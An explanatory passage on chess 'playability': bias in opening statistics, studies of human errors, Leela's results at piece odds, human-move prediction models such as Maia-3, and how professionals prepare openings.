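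This problem affects everyone who uses opening statistics, and its simplest form comes from differences in players' general strength. *Why Opening Statistics Are Wrong*, by the Lichess blogger D2D4C2C4, gives an invented example. Four people rated 1950, 2050, 2150 and 2250 play White. Each plays 100 games against opponents rated 100 points lower, 100 against equals and 100 against opponents rated 100 points higher, scoring 75%, 50% and 25% respectively. The two weaker players always choose opening X and the two stronger ones always choose Y. Across all the games, both openings score 50%. But if a database selects only games in which the two players' ratings average between 2000 and 2200, X scores 43.75% and Y scores 56.25%, because the selection includes the 1950 player's games only against stronger opponents and the 2250 player's only against weaker ones.

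Real statistics show the same distortion. In blitz games from January 2017, developing a knight on the first move (1.Nf3) appeared to score 5 percentage points better than advancing the king's pawn (1.e4). When the blogger grouped the games by White's rating alone, the difference fell to 1 point.

*Removing Skill Bias from Gaming Statistics* (Yang, 2018) describes the problem for games in general. Selecting games in which someone made a good move also selects better players, who go on to make other good moves. In one of Yang's invented examples, players who secured a certain outcome early in the game won 60% of the time. Based on their other results, they should have beaten their opponents 64% of the time, so the apparent advantage was probably a slight handicap.

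Park's predictions from ratings adjust for general strength, but not for knowledge of one line. A rating reflects a player's results with every opening, so a rating-adjusted score shows whether people do better in this line than in the rest of their games. *Why Opening Statistics Are Hard*, by the same blogger, describes an odd consequence. A player who opens with the queen's pawn scores well when Black replies with the queen's pawn, but badly against the Indian defences. The player then studies the Indian defences, gains rating points and meets stronger opponents. Their results against the queen's pawn reply get worse, although they handle those positions exactly as before.

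Park subtracted each opening's average, which removes the effect of knowing an opening better as a whole but not the effect of knowing one branch of it better. People often prepare particular branches, especially traps.

Random assignment could settle the matter. Park has announced an experiment in which players would take both sides of positions they had not chosen, but no results had appeared by early December 2026. A newcomer could expect to benefit from taking up the favoured side of a line if the skews persisted, but would first have to learn what the regulars know if they vanished. Under either explanation, the positions are unequal for the people who now reach them, because playability depends on what the players know.

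Engines offer another way around the selection problem, since a programmer can make them play any opening. Flick, Jensen and colleagues (2026), in *Opening Rankings from Engine Self-Play Are Less Certain Than They Look*, ran 17,400 games between copies of Stockfish at three reduced strengths. The best-scoring opening changed with the strength, but two of the leads depended on a single game, and the researchers found no reliable evidence that different openings suit different strengths. Each opening had 290 games at each strength. In simulations of ten openings that typically differed by about three percentage points, the leader after 290 games was the best opening only about 44% of the time. Park's median skew is smaller than three points, so engine tests would need far more games to detect it. As Flick and colleagues acknowledge, weakened engines also make different mistakes from people,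 so even a precise ranking would not show which openings suit human players.

### Errors by the side that stands worse

In *Intrinsic Chess Ratings*, Regan and Haworth (2011) found that players who were behind by a given amount made larger errors, on average, than players who were ahead by the same amount. Errors on both sides shrank as the evaluation approached zero. They used the engine Rybka 3 to analyse more than 150,000 games, and measured a move's error as the difference in evaluation between the engine's choice and the move the person made.

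*Understanding Distributions of Chess Performances*, by Regan, Macieja and Haworth, reports that players who were 0.51 to 0.60 pawns ahead made almost twice the average error of players in nearly level positions. For players who were behind by that amount, the error was regularly more than double. It would be strange if masters played half as well whenever they were half a pawn ahead, so the paper suggests that people judge the difference between two moves relative to the size of the existing advantage. That may be right, but it doesn't explain why players who are behind make larger errors than players who are ahead. Selection could explain part of that difference, since people who are having a bad day are behind more often.

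This asymmetry cannot explain Park's skews. Neither side is worse at an evaluation of zero, so the effect should disappear there. It should also be the same in all positions with the same evaluation, but Park found that some favour White and others favour Black.

Regan, Biswas and Zhou (2014), in *Human and Computer Preferences at Chess*, analysed 10,317 tournament games and found that people score 2–3% less from a given evaluation when it is their turn to move than when it is the opponent's. Their explanation is that the player to move has the first opportunity to blunder. The difference nearly disappears in games between engines, which rarely blunder. Each of Park's positions has a fixed side to move, so this effect would create a skew of about 0.01 against that side in every group of players. When Park added the side to move to the predictions, the replication slope barely changed, going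 from 0.691 to 0.684.

### Starting positions that nobody chose

The closest precedent for Park's study is Barthelemy's analysis of Chess960. Stockfish 17.1 gave White the advantage in 959 of the 960 starting positions, with an average of +0.33. The usual starting position, at +0.28, is typical. Difficulty, measured in bits, was less uniform. On average, White's first ten moves were slightly harder than Black's, but in the usual starting position Black's were harder (5.79 bits against 5.42).

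The weak correlation between the evaluation and the difference in bits is less striking than it sounds, because the evaluations have a standard deviation of only 0.12 pawns and a narrow range makes any correlation harder to detect. The evaluations also change as the engine searches deeper. The position with the highest evaluation at a depth of 30 plies, +0.81, had dropped to about +0.50 at 40 plies. Barthelemy calculated the bits and the correlation at a depth of only 15.

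Chess960 would be a good way to test whether the side with the harder decisions scores worse. The starting position is drawn at random, so players cannot choose one they have studied. A researcher would need about 3,000 games from each starting position, or nearly three million in all, to measure a skew of 0.018 with a standard error half that size.

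## Winning positions that people fail to win, and how far the evaluation still decides

Park's skews come from positions in which neither side has an advantage to lose. Once one side is better, people and engines differ more, because people give much of the advantage back. Keren (2026), in *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?*, a study of cheating, compared Stockfish, weakened to an Elo of 1500, with Lichess players rated 1500 to 1520. To express advantages as expected scores, Keren took Stockfish's own forecast of the result and fitted it, separately for each move number, to the results of games between weakened engines. A calibrated advantage of 0.70 should therefore be worth about 0.70 points per game to the engine. White's average scores after reaching each advantage were:

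| Calibrated advantage | People, from move 15 | Engine, from move 15 | People, from move 30 | Engine, from move 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

People scored 0.08 less than the engine on average, and the gap was widest for large advantages late in the game. In the bottom row, from move 30, the engine scored 0.31 above even and people scored 0.14 above even, less than half the engine's margin.

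The engine's scores don't match the first column very well, so it is safer to compare the engine with the people than to compare either with the calibration. The ratings also aren't equivalent, since Stockfish's 1500 and Lichess's 1500 come from different pools. Keren attributes the gap to people's calculation errors and time pressure, which is plausible, but the table doesn't test that explanation. The weakened engine errs by sometimes picking a slightly worse move at random, while a person may overlook the loss of a queen. Large errors by either player make the earlier advantage matter less, so a low conversion rate doesn't necessarily mean that the player who was ahead played worse than the opponent.

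### Errors in endings with a known result

Keren's advantages are still engine estimates. Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, avoided estimates by studying only positions with at most six pieces, for which a tablebase gives the result with perfect play. They defined a blunder as a move that turns a win into a draw or loss, or a draw into a loss. They left out lost positions, where no move can be a blunder. That gave them 24.6 million decisions by amateurs on an internet chess server and 880,000 from international tournaments.

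Their main measure of difficulty is simple. If a position has n legal moves and b of them are blunders, its blunder potential is b/n, the chance that a random move would be a blunder. People do much better than random. Anderson and colleagues found that a player who is c times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder fits the data fairly well. Such a player blunders with probability

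b / (c × (n − b) + b)

The best fit for c was about 15 for the online players and about 100 for the tournament players, which gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Online players (c = 15) | Tournament players (c = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

The formula also gives a rough check on the example of five only moves, which assumed that Black finds each one 90% of the time. A tournament player would match that rate with about 12 legal moves in each position. With the same number of legal moves, an online player would find each only move 58% of the time, and so would hold the draw in about 7 games out of 100.

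To compare difficulty with skill and time, the researchers first looked at the effects of skill and time among positions with the same blunder potential. Stronger players blundered less at every level of difficulty. But among online players rated 1200 to 1800, the strongest blundered more often than the weakest when their positions had a blunder potential 0.2 higher. Tournament players rated 2700 blundered more often at a potential of 0.9 than online players rated 1200 did at 0.3. The online games in this comparison gave each player three minutes, and the blunder rate hardly changed until a player had about ten seconds left. Players who spent longer on a move blundered more, even in the same position, presumably because they thought longest when they didn't know what to do.

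The researchers then tried to predict individual blunders. They took 600,000 online decisions, half of them blunders, and trained a program to tell which were which from different kinds of information:

| Information given to the program | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Time left on the clock | 53% |
| Both players' ratings | 55% |
| Blunder potential | 73% |
| All measures of difficulty, including the opponent's possible replies | 75% |
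| Difficulty, ratings and time together | 75% |

Difficulty predicted errors far better than skill or time, and adding the other two did not improve the predictions. Skill still matters in chess, because small differences in blunder rate add up over many decisions. Suppose a stronger player blunders in 4% of decisions and a weaker one in 6%. Knowing which of them made each move would let the program classify only about 55% of a balanced sample correctly, as in the table. But over 20 such decisions, the stronger player avoids blundering 44% of the time and the weaker one 29%. The ranking also depends on how much each factor varied in the sample, where difficulty ranged from positions with a single losing move to positions with a single saving one. When the researchers compared only decisions within each of 25 common positions, the player's rating alone predicted 62% correctly.

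In a few common positions, stronger online players blundered more often than weaker ones, and nobody has explained why. The players already had a forced win and could only spoil it, so they weren't setting traps.

### Starting a piece down

Games at piece odds, where the stronger player starts without a piece, are a harder test of how well the evaluation predicts the result. When Stockfish plays itself, the side at −2.00 loses more than 99% of the time, and a missing knight or rook is a bigger handicap than that. Yet special versions of Leela beat strong players from such positions on Lichess.

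Many of these games are casual, and *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, a collection of results by rating and handicap, probably flatters Leela. Its compiler won more often than the figures predicted, and a single user supplied over a thousand games in one rating band. An event in November 2025 was stricter. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025), by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, describes how players at a chess club, with prize money for wins and draws, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. Leela moved at blitz speed, without a rook in most games, and still won 18 of the 31 games at rook odds. The table puts these results beside those of faster games:

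| What Leela gives up | Time for the human player | Opponents | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | 15 min + 10 s a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 14, 2, 2 | 83% |
| Rook | Mostly 3 min + 2 s | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | All rook-odds players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 71% |
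| Rook | 90 min + 30 s | The titled players among them | 9, 5, 3 | 68% |
| Two knights | 90 min + 30 s | Lower-rated players in Jerusalem | 1, 3, 1 | 50% |

Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela is now an even match for a player rated about 2400 when it gives rook odds and about 2600 when it gives knight odds. The estimates are based on so few games that they could easily be a hundred points out. Also, many of the Jerusalem players were teenagers, who tend to be stronger than their ratings.

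A queen for a knight is a still larger handicap. In Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to win more games than they lost over 30 consecutive blitz games. Leela scored over 86% in the first 300 games, against international masters and a few grandmasters who had three minutes per game. Kaufman then allowed an extra second per move, which helped a great deal because beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, came out ahead, by 20 to 14. The next best, Felix Xie, lost 25 to 32. Players often couldn't break through a closed position without giving back material, and some failed to win endings where they were still a piece up.

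More time helps people convert at rook odds too. By Kaufman's figures, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 in blitz but 2321 in slow games. He considers a gap of about 500 points usual between these speeds, and this one is about 600, though the two groups of opponents were very different.

Everyone who won at rook odds in Jerusalem had an accuracy of at least 97%, while some players lost with 90% to 92%. Accuracy is Lichess's score for a whole game, based on how much Win% each move loses. The Win% curve is nearly flat when one side is far ahead, so a player who stays a rook up can make several inaccurate moves and still have high accuracy. Winners would therefore have scored high in any case, and Kaufman goes too far in inferring that winning even with an extra rook requires near-perfect play.

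### How Leela exploits human errors

Strength alone doesn't explain these results. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) reports that the best earlier result at knight odds against grandmasters, at 15 minutes plus 10 seconds, came from the engine Komodo Dragon, which scored 33% over three matches, with 3 wins, 8 draws and 10 losses. Leela scored 83% against Lenderman. The opponents differed and the Lenderman match was unofficial, so only part of the improvement may come from the special training. Still, *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (Leela Chess Zero, 2024) reports that the ordinary Leela networks played worse the more pieces were missing, and sometimes evaluated positions as if absent bishops were still on the board.

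The special networks learn from games in which one side starts with fewer pieces and the other side plays like a person. Kolby Mcgowan, who generated some of these games, explains in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* that the two sides never swap colours. The network therefore learns to predict good odds play for one colour and human play for the other. An ordinary search would undo this because it concentrates more on the opponent's best replies as it goes deeper. The developers keep the opponent's predicted replies fixed so that the search still allows for human mistakes. The result is closer to the weighted average that defines playability than to minimax.

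This leads to moves that would be poor against another engine. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* shows Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange and choosing odd pawn structures that people have little experience with. The predictions describe an average person, so a version fitted to one opponent's past games might do even better.

Material still counts for a lot in these games. The developers estimate that each extra point of material Leela gives up, with a knight worth 3 and a queen 9, lowers its performance by roughly 70 Elo points. A player rated 70 points above an opponent has an expected score of 60%. That is close to the 59% that Lichess's formula gives at +1.00, although a point of material is not the same unit as a point of engine evaluation. Leela wins from lost positions because it is much stronger than its opponents, and it would win more often with the missing piece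 on the board.

### Game 5 of the 2026 title match

Between players of equal class, too, a position's evaluation can differ from how hard it is to play. In November 2026 the challenger, Javokhir Sindarov, won the fifth game of his world championship match against Gukesh Dommaraju after four draws. According to Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 5* (2026), the position was objectively equal after Sindarov, playing White, advanced the king's pawn on move 13, but White's side was more pleasant to play. On move 15 Sindarov made a natural rook move when advancing the h-pawn was stronger, and Gukesh exchanged pieces to free his position. After Gukesh's 21st move the game looked level again, and further exchanges would probably have led to a draw.

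Sindarov kept the game difficult by pushing his h-pawn to the sixth rank, close to the black king. Gukesh was also behind on the clock, having spent 25 minutes on his tenth move. The players had two hours each and received more time only at move 41, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026). On move 31 Gukesh offered to exchange queens. ChessBase's *World Championship Game 5* (2026) calls this the first major mistake of the match because it led to a lost rook ending. Sindarov made no mistakes in the ending and won on move 47.

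Between moves 21 and 31 the evaluation did not favour White, but Black had the harder task. From move 31 onwards, White's advantage in the evaluation decided the game. The annotations are weak evidence that the h-pawn caused the mistake, because the annotators already knew the result. If Gukesh had kept the queens on and drawn, they might not have commented on the same pawn moves. Even elite players don't always convert large advantages. Lichess' *WCC 2026 Round 9* (2026) reports that in game 9 Sindarov twice lost a large advantage in time trouble and only drew.

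### When playability should outweigh the evaluation

Cases like these suggest that players should care more about playability than about the evaluation. This argument assumes that results depend on the moves people actually make, that people's errors depend on the position, and that the moves a player is considering differ little in evaluation. If all three are true, the player should choose the move that gives the opponent the hardest problems.

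The evaluation still matters, even though results depend on the moves people make. In every column of Keren's table, the average score rises with the advantage. According to the first curve in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, half a pawn near equality is worth more to a grandmaster than to Stockfish, probably because the better side is usually also easier to play. In an unfamiliar position, the evaluation may be the best evidence a player has of how playable it is.

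The work on endgame blunders strongly supports the claim that errors depend on the position, at least for simple endings. But to use this at the board, a player must recognise which positions will trouble the opponent. Anderson and colleagues tested something similar with an online quiz. For each question, participants saw two endgame positions, with the players' ratings and remaining times, and chose the one in which White had blundered. The 720 participants were right 69% of the time, while the researchers' program, which had access to a tablebase, was right 79% of the time. People can judge difficulty to some extent, but they are often wrong. A player must also judge whether a position is harder for the opponent than for themselves, which the quiz did not test.

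The premise that fails most often is that the candidate moves differ little in evaluation. It is safest when all the moves have the same game-theoretic value, because the player then gives up nothing that perfect play could have secured. A lost position is the clearest case. In a knight-odds game against the grandmaster Awonder Liang, Leela allowed a brilliant forced checkmate when it could have prolonged the game by giving up a rook. Kaufman defended the choice in *GM Awonder Liang vs Leela Knight Odds Rapid match* (2024). Both moves lost against perfect play, but even a grandmaster might miss the checkmate, whereas winning with an extra rook would have been easy. Most of Leela's tricks in odds games also come in lost positions, so they are poor evidence that a player in a sound position should give something up to make the game harder for the opponent.

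The same reasoning can apply in a won position. The five people who beat Leela at rook odds in Jerusalem did so by simplifying into winning endings. A player who returns some material to reach an easy ending may see the evaluation fall from +8.00 to +4.00 without changing the game-theoretic value, which is still a win. Gukesh's exchange of queens also simplified the position, but it turned a level game into a lost one. Before simplifying, a player needs to know the value of the ending, even if it looks easy to play.

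Nobody knows for certain the game-theoretic value of a position outside the tablebases, but Stockfish's results against itself give a fair indication. The side at −0.50 loses about 8% of games, and the side at −1.50 about 92%. Where a drop in evaluation falls on the scale therefore matters more than its size. A move that lowers the evaluation from −0.50 to −1.50 probably turns a draw into a loss, while one that lowers it from +3.00 to +2.00 almost certainly keeps a win.

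A move that worsens the evaluation can still be the better choice if the opponent is likely enough to go wrong. Suppose a grandmaster can keep the position at 0.00 or set a trap for an equally strong opponent. If the opponent misses the right reply, the evaluation rises to +2.00, where grandmasters score about 82%. If the opponent finds it, the evaluation falls below zero. The trap is worth setting when its average score is above the 50% expected at 0.00. The last column below uses the blunder formula for tournament players to estimate how many wrong replies there would have to be, alongside the one right reply, for the opponent to miss it often enough.

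| Evaluation if the opponent finds the reply | Grandmaster's expected score then | How often the opponent must miss it | Wrong replies needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.30 | 44% | 15% | 18 |
| −0.50 | 41% | 23% | 29 |
| −1.00 | 32% | 36% | 57 |
| −2.00 | 18% | 50% | 100 |

A typical middlegame position has 30 or 40 legal moves, so by this estimate an ordinary trap can justify a risk of about half a pawn but not of a whole one. The formula comes from endings with few pieces and counts all wrong replies equally, so a well-hidden refutation could justify a bigger risk. Park's median skew would justify a risk of only about a tenth of a pawn. A much weaker opponent, or one with seconds left, is more likely to miss the right reply often enough to justify the risk.

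## Programs that predict human moves

A player considering a trap needs to know how likely the opponent is to fall into it. The blunder formula for endings gives a rough answer, but it treats all wrong replies as equally tempting, whereas human-move models give each legal move its own probability.

### Training on real moves

The training data are positions from real games. For each position, the model receives the board, the players' ratings and often the last few moves, and outputs a probability for each legal move. The training program then computes a penalty of −log2(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the move the player actually made. It adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this for billions of positions.

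Suppose half of all players at some level choose move A in a position, 30% choose B and 20% choose C. A model with exactly these probabilities receives a penalty of 1 bit when the player chose A, 1.74 bits for B and 2.32 bits for C, or 1.49 bits on average. A model that gives A 90% and the others 5% each receives an average penalty of 2.24 bits. The true frequencies always give the lowest average penalty, so training pushes the model towards them. This is true however good or bad the moves are, so the model should give C 20% even if C loses a rook.

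Engines that learn from self-play are trained to find winning moves rather than human ones. Leela's network also outputs move probabilities, but training pushes them towards the moves that Leela's own search preferred. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) used the same network design to play strong chess and to predict human moves. A version trained on engine games made Leela over 100 Elo points stronger than an older network of similar size did, and a version trained on Lichess blitz games became Maia-3, a model of human play.

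### From Maia to Maia-3

Before the first Maia, the usual way to produce a human-like opponent was to limit an engine's search depth. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) found that versions of Stockfish weakened this way matched only 33–41% of human moves. The strongest versions tested were the best predictors, even for fairly weak players. Limiting the depth weakened Stockfish without making its mistakes the ones people make.

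Maia consists of nine neural networks, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900, each trained on 12 million Lichess games between players in that band. The best network predicted about 53% of players' moves, and each was most accurate for players rated close to its own band. Letting the networks search ahead lowered their accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, presumably because a search finds things that the players missed.

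The separate networks sometimes made inconsistent predictions, such as that players at one level would find a move, slightly stronger players would miss it, and still stronger ones would find it. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that takes both players' ratings as input. Its predicted probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 27% of positions, compared with 1% for the old networks. Changing the player's own rating altered the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6%.

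Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), uses the full list of moves played so far, much as a language model uses the preceding text. It also predicts how long a player will think and when a player will resign. Monroe and colleagues compared all four models on about 884,000 positions from Lichess blitz games, leaving out the opening moves and time trouble:

| Model | Information besides the board | Human moves matched |
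|---|---|---|
| Maia (2020), using the closest rating band | The player's rating | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 (2024) | Both players' ratings | 52.0% |
| Allie (2024), without search | Ratings and all earlier moves | 55.7% |
| Maia-3 (2026) | Both players' ratings and the last seven positions | 57.1% |

Earlier moves hardly ever affect which move is best, but they may show what plan a player is following. In a small version of Maia-3, adding the last seven positions raised move-prediction accuracy from 54.0% to 55.4%. Going back 31 positions brought no further improvement.

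No model can predict human moves with 100% accuracy. In the example with moves A, B and C, the best a model can do is predict A every time, which is right half the time. Players differ from one another, and as Tang and colleagues point out, the same player won't always make the same decision in the same position. Nobody knows exactly what the highest possible accuracy is. Monroe and colleagues suspect that predictions for weaker players are already close to it, because accuracy levels off at around 50% and larger networks barely improve it. Strong players are more consistent, but their moves are harder to work out, so better models still improve predictions for them.

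Accuracy is also an incomplete measure because it depends only on which move a model rates most likely. The model that gave A 90% would match the same number of moves as the perfect one, even though it badly underestimates B and C, and an estimate of playability depends on all the probabilities.

### Adding the clock and the individual player

None of the four models uses the time remaining to predict the next move. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* introduced a model in November 2026 that receives both players' clocks, the time control and the time spent on recent moves. To isolate the effect, the researchers trained a second network in the same way but without this information. The time information raised accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points overall, from 55.5% to 56.2%, but by 2.5 points, to 59.1%, for players with less than 5% of their starting time left.

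A larger version beat Maia-3 by 4.9 points in such positions. This comparison is less fair, because Maia-3's training data leave out everything after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock. Under the conditions that Monroe and colleagues used to test Maia-3, the larger version led by 0.4 points.

The clock matters more for predicting mistakes. In the time-trouble positions described earlier, the model that used the clock nearly matched the players' blunder rate of 11.6%, while the model without it blundered on only 9.5% of moves.

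*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) had already added the clock to a model of rapid games and gained 2.4 points overall. That improvement is bigger, but the starting model was weaker, so it doesn't show that the clock matters more in rapid games.

Other researchers have tried to predict the moves of individual players. Adapting the original Maia to one person took about 5,000 games, and fewer than 1% of Lichess players have played that many. Tang, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Imitate with Less*, reduced this to 20 games. Their system represents each player by a list of numbers, and first learns these lists for people who have played many games. For a player it hasn't seen, it finds the person in this group who plays most similarly, then adjusts that person's numbers to fit the new player's 20 games.

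Adding the player's identity raised the model's accuracy from 51.4% to 53.2%, or about one more correct prediction in every 55 moves. The gain is impressive for so little data, but it suggests that identity adds little once the model knows the position and the rating. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) found that knowing the player helped most in the opening, where people tend to repeat themselves.

The share of a player's moves that a program predicts correctly may be the wrong test of how well it imitates that player. In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) adapted Maia-2 to 16 world champions and argue that accuracy penalises the natural variation in a person's play. When they added a short search, accuracy fell but the overall style became more like the champion's. They measured style with their own metric, so the improvement depends on whether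 that metric captures what people mean by style.

### From move probabilities to playability

To estimate playability, one can combine the model's probabilities with an engine's evaluations. Suppose White is to move and the three moves lead to evaluations of 0.00, −0.30 and −3.00. Lichess's formula turns each evaluation into an expected score, and the probabilities serve as weights:

| Move | Predicted probability | Evaluation afterwards | White's expected score | Probability × score |
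|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.00 | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| B | 0.3 | −0.30 | 47.2% | 14.2% |
| C | 0.2 | −3.00 | 24.9% | 5.0% |

The last column adds up to about 44%. The engine bases its evaluation on White playing A, so it shows 0.00, which the formula converts to 50%. Nearly all of the difference comes from C, the least likely move. If time trouble raised the probability of C to 0.3 and lowered that of A to 0.4, the estimate would fall to about 42%. If a model gave C only half its true probability and moved the rest to A, the estimate would be about 47%, roughly halving the difference from the engine.

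This calculation makes almost every position look worse for the side to move, because no move can improve on the evaluation of the best one. The result therefore doesn't mean that White is 6 points worse off than in an ordinary equal position. The average loss here is 0.3 × 30 + 0.2 × 300, or 69 centipawns. In the games that *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* used to measure the quality of play, people with plenty of time lost an average of about 60 centipawns per move, so by that standard the position is only slightly harder than usual.

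Black will make mistakes too. Suppose that after A, Black faces an equally difficult choice, so that White's expected score there is 56% instead of 50%. White's total then rises from 44% to about 47%. Repeating this calculation to the end of the game would give the weighted average that defines playability, but there are far too many lines, as in a complete engine search. It is more practical to let the model play both sides many times, choosing moves at random according to its probabilities, and average the results.

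Maia-3 also has a second output that predicts whether White will win, draw or lose. It is trained on the results of human games, so it estimates playability directly. A small version predicted the correct result 62.8% of the time. In the November model, clock information raised this accuracy from 60.8% to 64.9%, with much of the gain in games decided by time trouble. These percentages don't show whether the predicted chances are accurate. To be useful here, a forecast of 60% has to come true about 60% of the time. The task is also hard to learn. Kumar S included a similar output in Otter, but its predictions barely improved during training.

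The shortcut has the same selection problem as opening statistics, because the model also learns from games in which people chose their own lines. Park notes that none of the earlier models ranks positions by how well people score from them when the engine evaluations are equal. The 1,661 positions in Park's study would be a good test of Maia-3's forecasts.

### Limits of the predictions

Small errors add up when a model plays out a whole game. If each prediction were right 57% of the time, independently of the others, the model would get ten moves in a row right only about 0.4% of the time. That matters little if its mistakes average out, but a consistent bias accumulates. A player who blunders on 9.5% of moves gets through ten moves without a blunder 37% of the time, compared with 29% at the true rate of 11.6%.

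Kumar S says that models of this kind systematically underpredict blunders, because blunders are rare and a sensible move is usually more likely. This is true if one looks only at the most likely move. In the example, a program that always played A would never lose the rook, and White's predicted score would be 50% again. This probably explains why the version of Maia trained on players rated 1100 is rated about 1600 on real chess sites, according to *ChessArena* (2025). The objection is weaker when the program samples from all its probabilities, as the clock-aware model did when it nearly matched the human blunder rate. Even then, the model could get the overall rate right but predict blunders in the wrong positions.

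The probabilities are also averages over a population. A 20% chance of C could mean that every player makes the mistake one time in five, or that a fifth of players always make it and the rest never do. The average score is 44% in both cases, but in the second, each opponent scores either 25% or about 49%, and the model can't predict which without information about that person.

Most of the training data come from fast games on one website, Lichess. In *UniMaia*, Siu and Istead (2026) tested several models on over-the-board games from 2020 to 2024. Allie matched 55.7% of those moves, slightly more than the 53.9% it matched on a comparable set of Lichess games. Accuracy therefore doesn't drop sharply in these games, but the over-the-board players may have been stronger, which would make their moves easier to predict. Siu and Istead warn that models trained on Lichess may carry over imperfectly.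 The result also doesn't show whether a model can predict how often a player with an hour left on the clock will blunder.

Data on grandmasters are especially scarce. Maia-3's training gives each 100-point rating band an equal share, but according to Carlson everyone above 2600 is in a single band. In one middlegame position, raising the rating input to 3200 cut the probability of the top move from 0.65 to 0.27, a change that so little data can't justify. Collecting more games is also difficult, because in Carlson's samples of players rated above 3000 on Lichess, between 76% and 98% of the moves came from bots or accounts the site had flagged for breaking its rules.

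Carlson tried to make up for this by having Stockfish evaluate the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranks as most likely and training a small network to adjust their probabilities. Together with information about the individual player, this raised accuracy for players rated above 3000 from 61.1% to 68.4% in a test on 105 people. But among players rated above 2800, the improvement came from positions where they chose the move Stockfish ranked first. Where they chose another move, the predictions were slightly worse than Maia-3's. The new model better reflects how often elite players find the best move, but playability depends mainly on when they fail to find it.

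Finally, the models' predictions come without explanations. A player can't tell from a 20% chance of C whether people overlook a bishop on the far side of the board or misjudge the ending that follows. Monroe and colleagues found that many of Maia-3's internal signals correspond to things chess players recognise, such as a pinned knight or a king in danger of a back-rank mate. These findings are a start, but they are still far from explaining why people choose a particular move.

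It is unclear whether professionals prepare with these models, and players rarely reveal how they prepare. Researchers mostly have other uses in mind, such as practice opponents, coaching and detecting cheats. A professional preparing for a classical game would need to predict one elite opponent who has plenty of time to think, but these models have learned mainly from ordinary players in fast games.

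## Opening preparation when both players have the same engine

To prepare for a game, professionals analyse and memorise opening moves. They use engines of practically the same strength, so a player who finds the best move in a position has to assume that the opponent can find it too. But the two players have studied different positions, so a large part of preparation is finding one that is sound under engine analysis and that the opponent has probably never studied.

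### Preparing for one opponent

Preparation starts with the opponent's past games. A player with White looks up how the opponent has answered each first move and which variations they repeat. Predictable players are easy to prepare for. Anicker mentions a French grandmaster who faced a computer-prepared piece sacrifice 18 moves into a favourite opening. He was Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, who lost the game to Fabiano Caruana at the 2021 Candidates Tournament, which selects the world championship challenger.

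Suppose the opponent nearly always reaches the same position after eight moves. The player asks the engine for several moves at once and compares them with a database of master games. The result might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| White's ninth move | Evaluation | Share of earlier master games |
|---|---|---|
| A | +0.35 | 70% |
| B | +0.31 | 28% |
| C | +0.12 | 2% |
| D | −0.60 | None |

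The engine ranks A first, but the opponent will have an answer ready for it, and probably for B as well. Move D is too weak. Move C is 23 centipawns worse than A, or about four points over a hundred games by the grandmaster curve in the first section, but the opponent may never have looked at it. In *Hand versus chip*, Speelman (2025) describes players passing over the best move and searching further down the engine's list for one that a rival could have overlooked or discarded. Speelman is an English grandmaster who has twice helped a challenger prepare for a title match.

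Next the player analyses Black's replies to C. White needs only one good move in each position, but must have an answer to every reply Black might plausibly choose. If Black has two plausible replies at each move, ten more moves produce 2^10, or 1,024, lines, and the game can follow only one. Defector notes that title contenders know they will never play most of what they prepare.

Deciding which replies are plausible takes human judgment. A weak reply that looks natural deserves more attention than a strong one that nobody would consider. Speelman advises players to direct the engine instead of just following it, because an opponent may choose a move they haven't analysed. Even if that move should lose, knowing this doesn't help much during the game.

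A title contender can't do all this alone. Seconds, the strong players hired to help, typically divide the openings among themselves and check one another's work. ChessBase's *The hour of the seconds* (2026) reports that Nodirbek Abdusattorov revealed before this year's title match that he was on the team helping his compatriot Javokhir Sindarov. A contender's team collects its analysis in files, which are trees of moves with evaluations and comments. The contender then has to learn them, and reviews the most likely lines shortly before each game.

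During the game, each player tries to guess where the other's preparation ends, and the best clue is how long the other takes to move. In the tenth game of the 2012 title match, Viswanathan Anand played a fifth move that could have surprised Boris Gelfand, but Gelfand answered immediately. This was a sign of full preparation, according to The Week in Chess' *Gelfand holds easily with black against Anand's Sicilian in Game 10* (2012). In the twelfth game, Anand sacrificed a pawn on move 8, and Gelfand thought for a long time. According to the international chess federation, FIDE (2012), he then found a good solution, returning the pawn and sacrificing another to activate his pieces. Anand accepted that he had no advantage.

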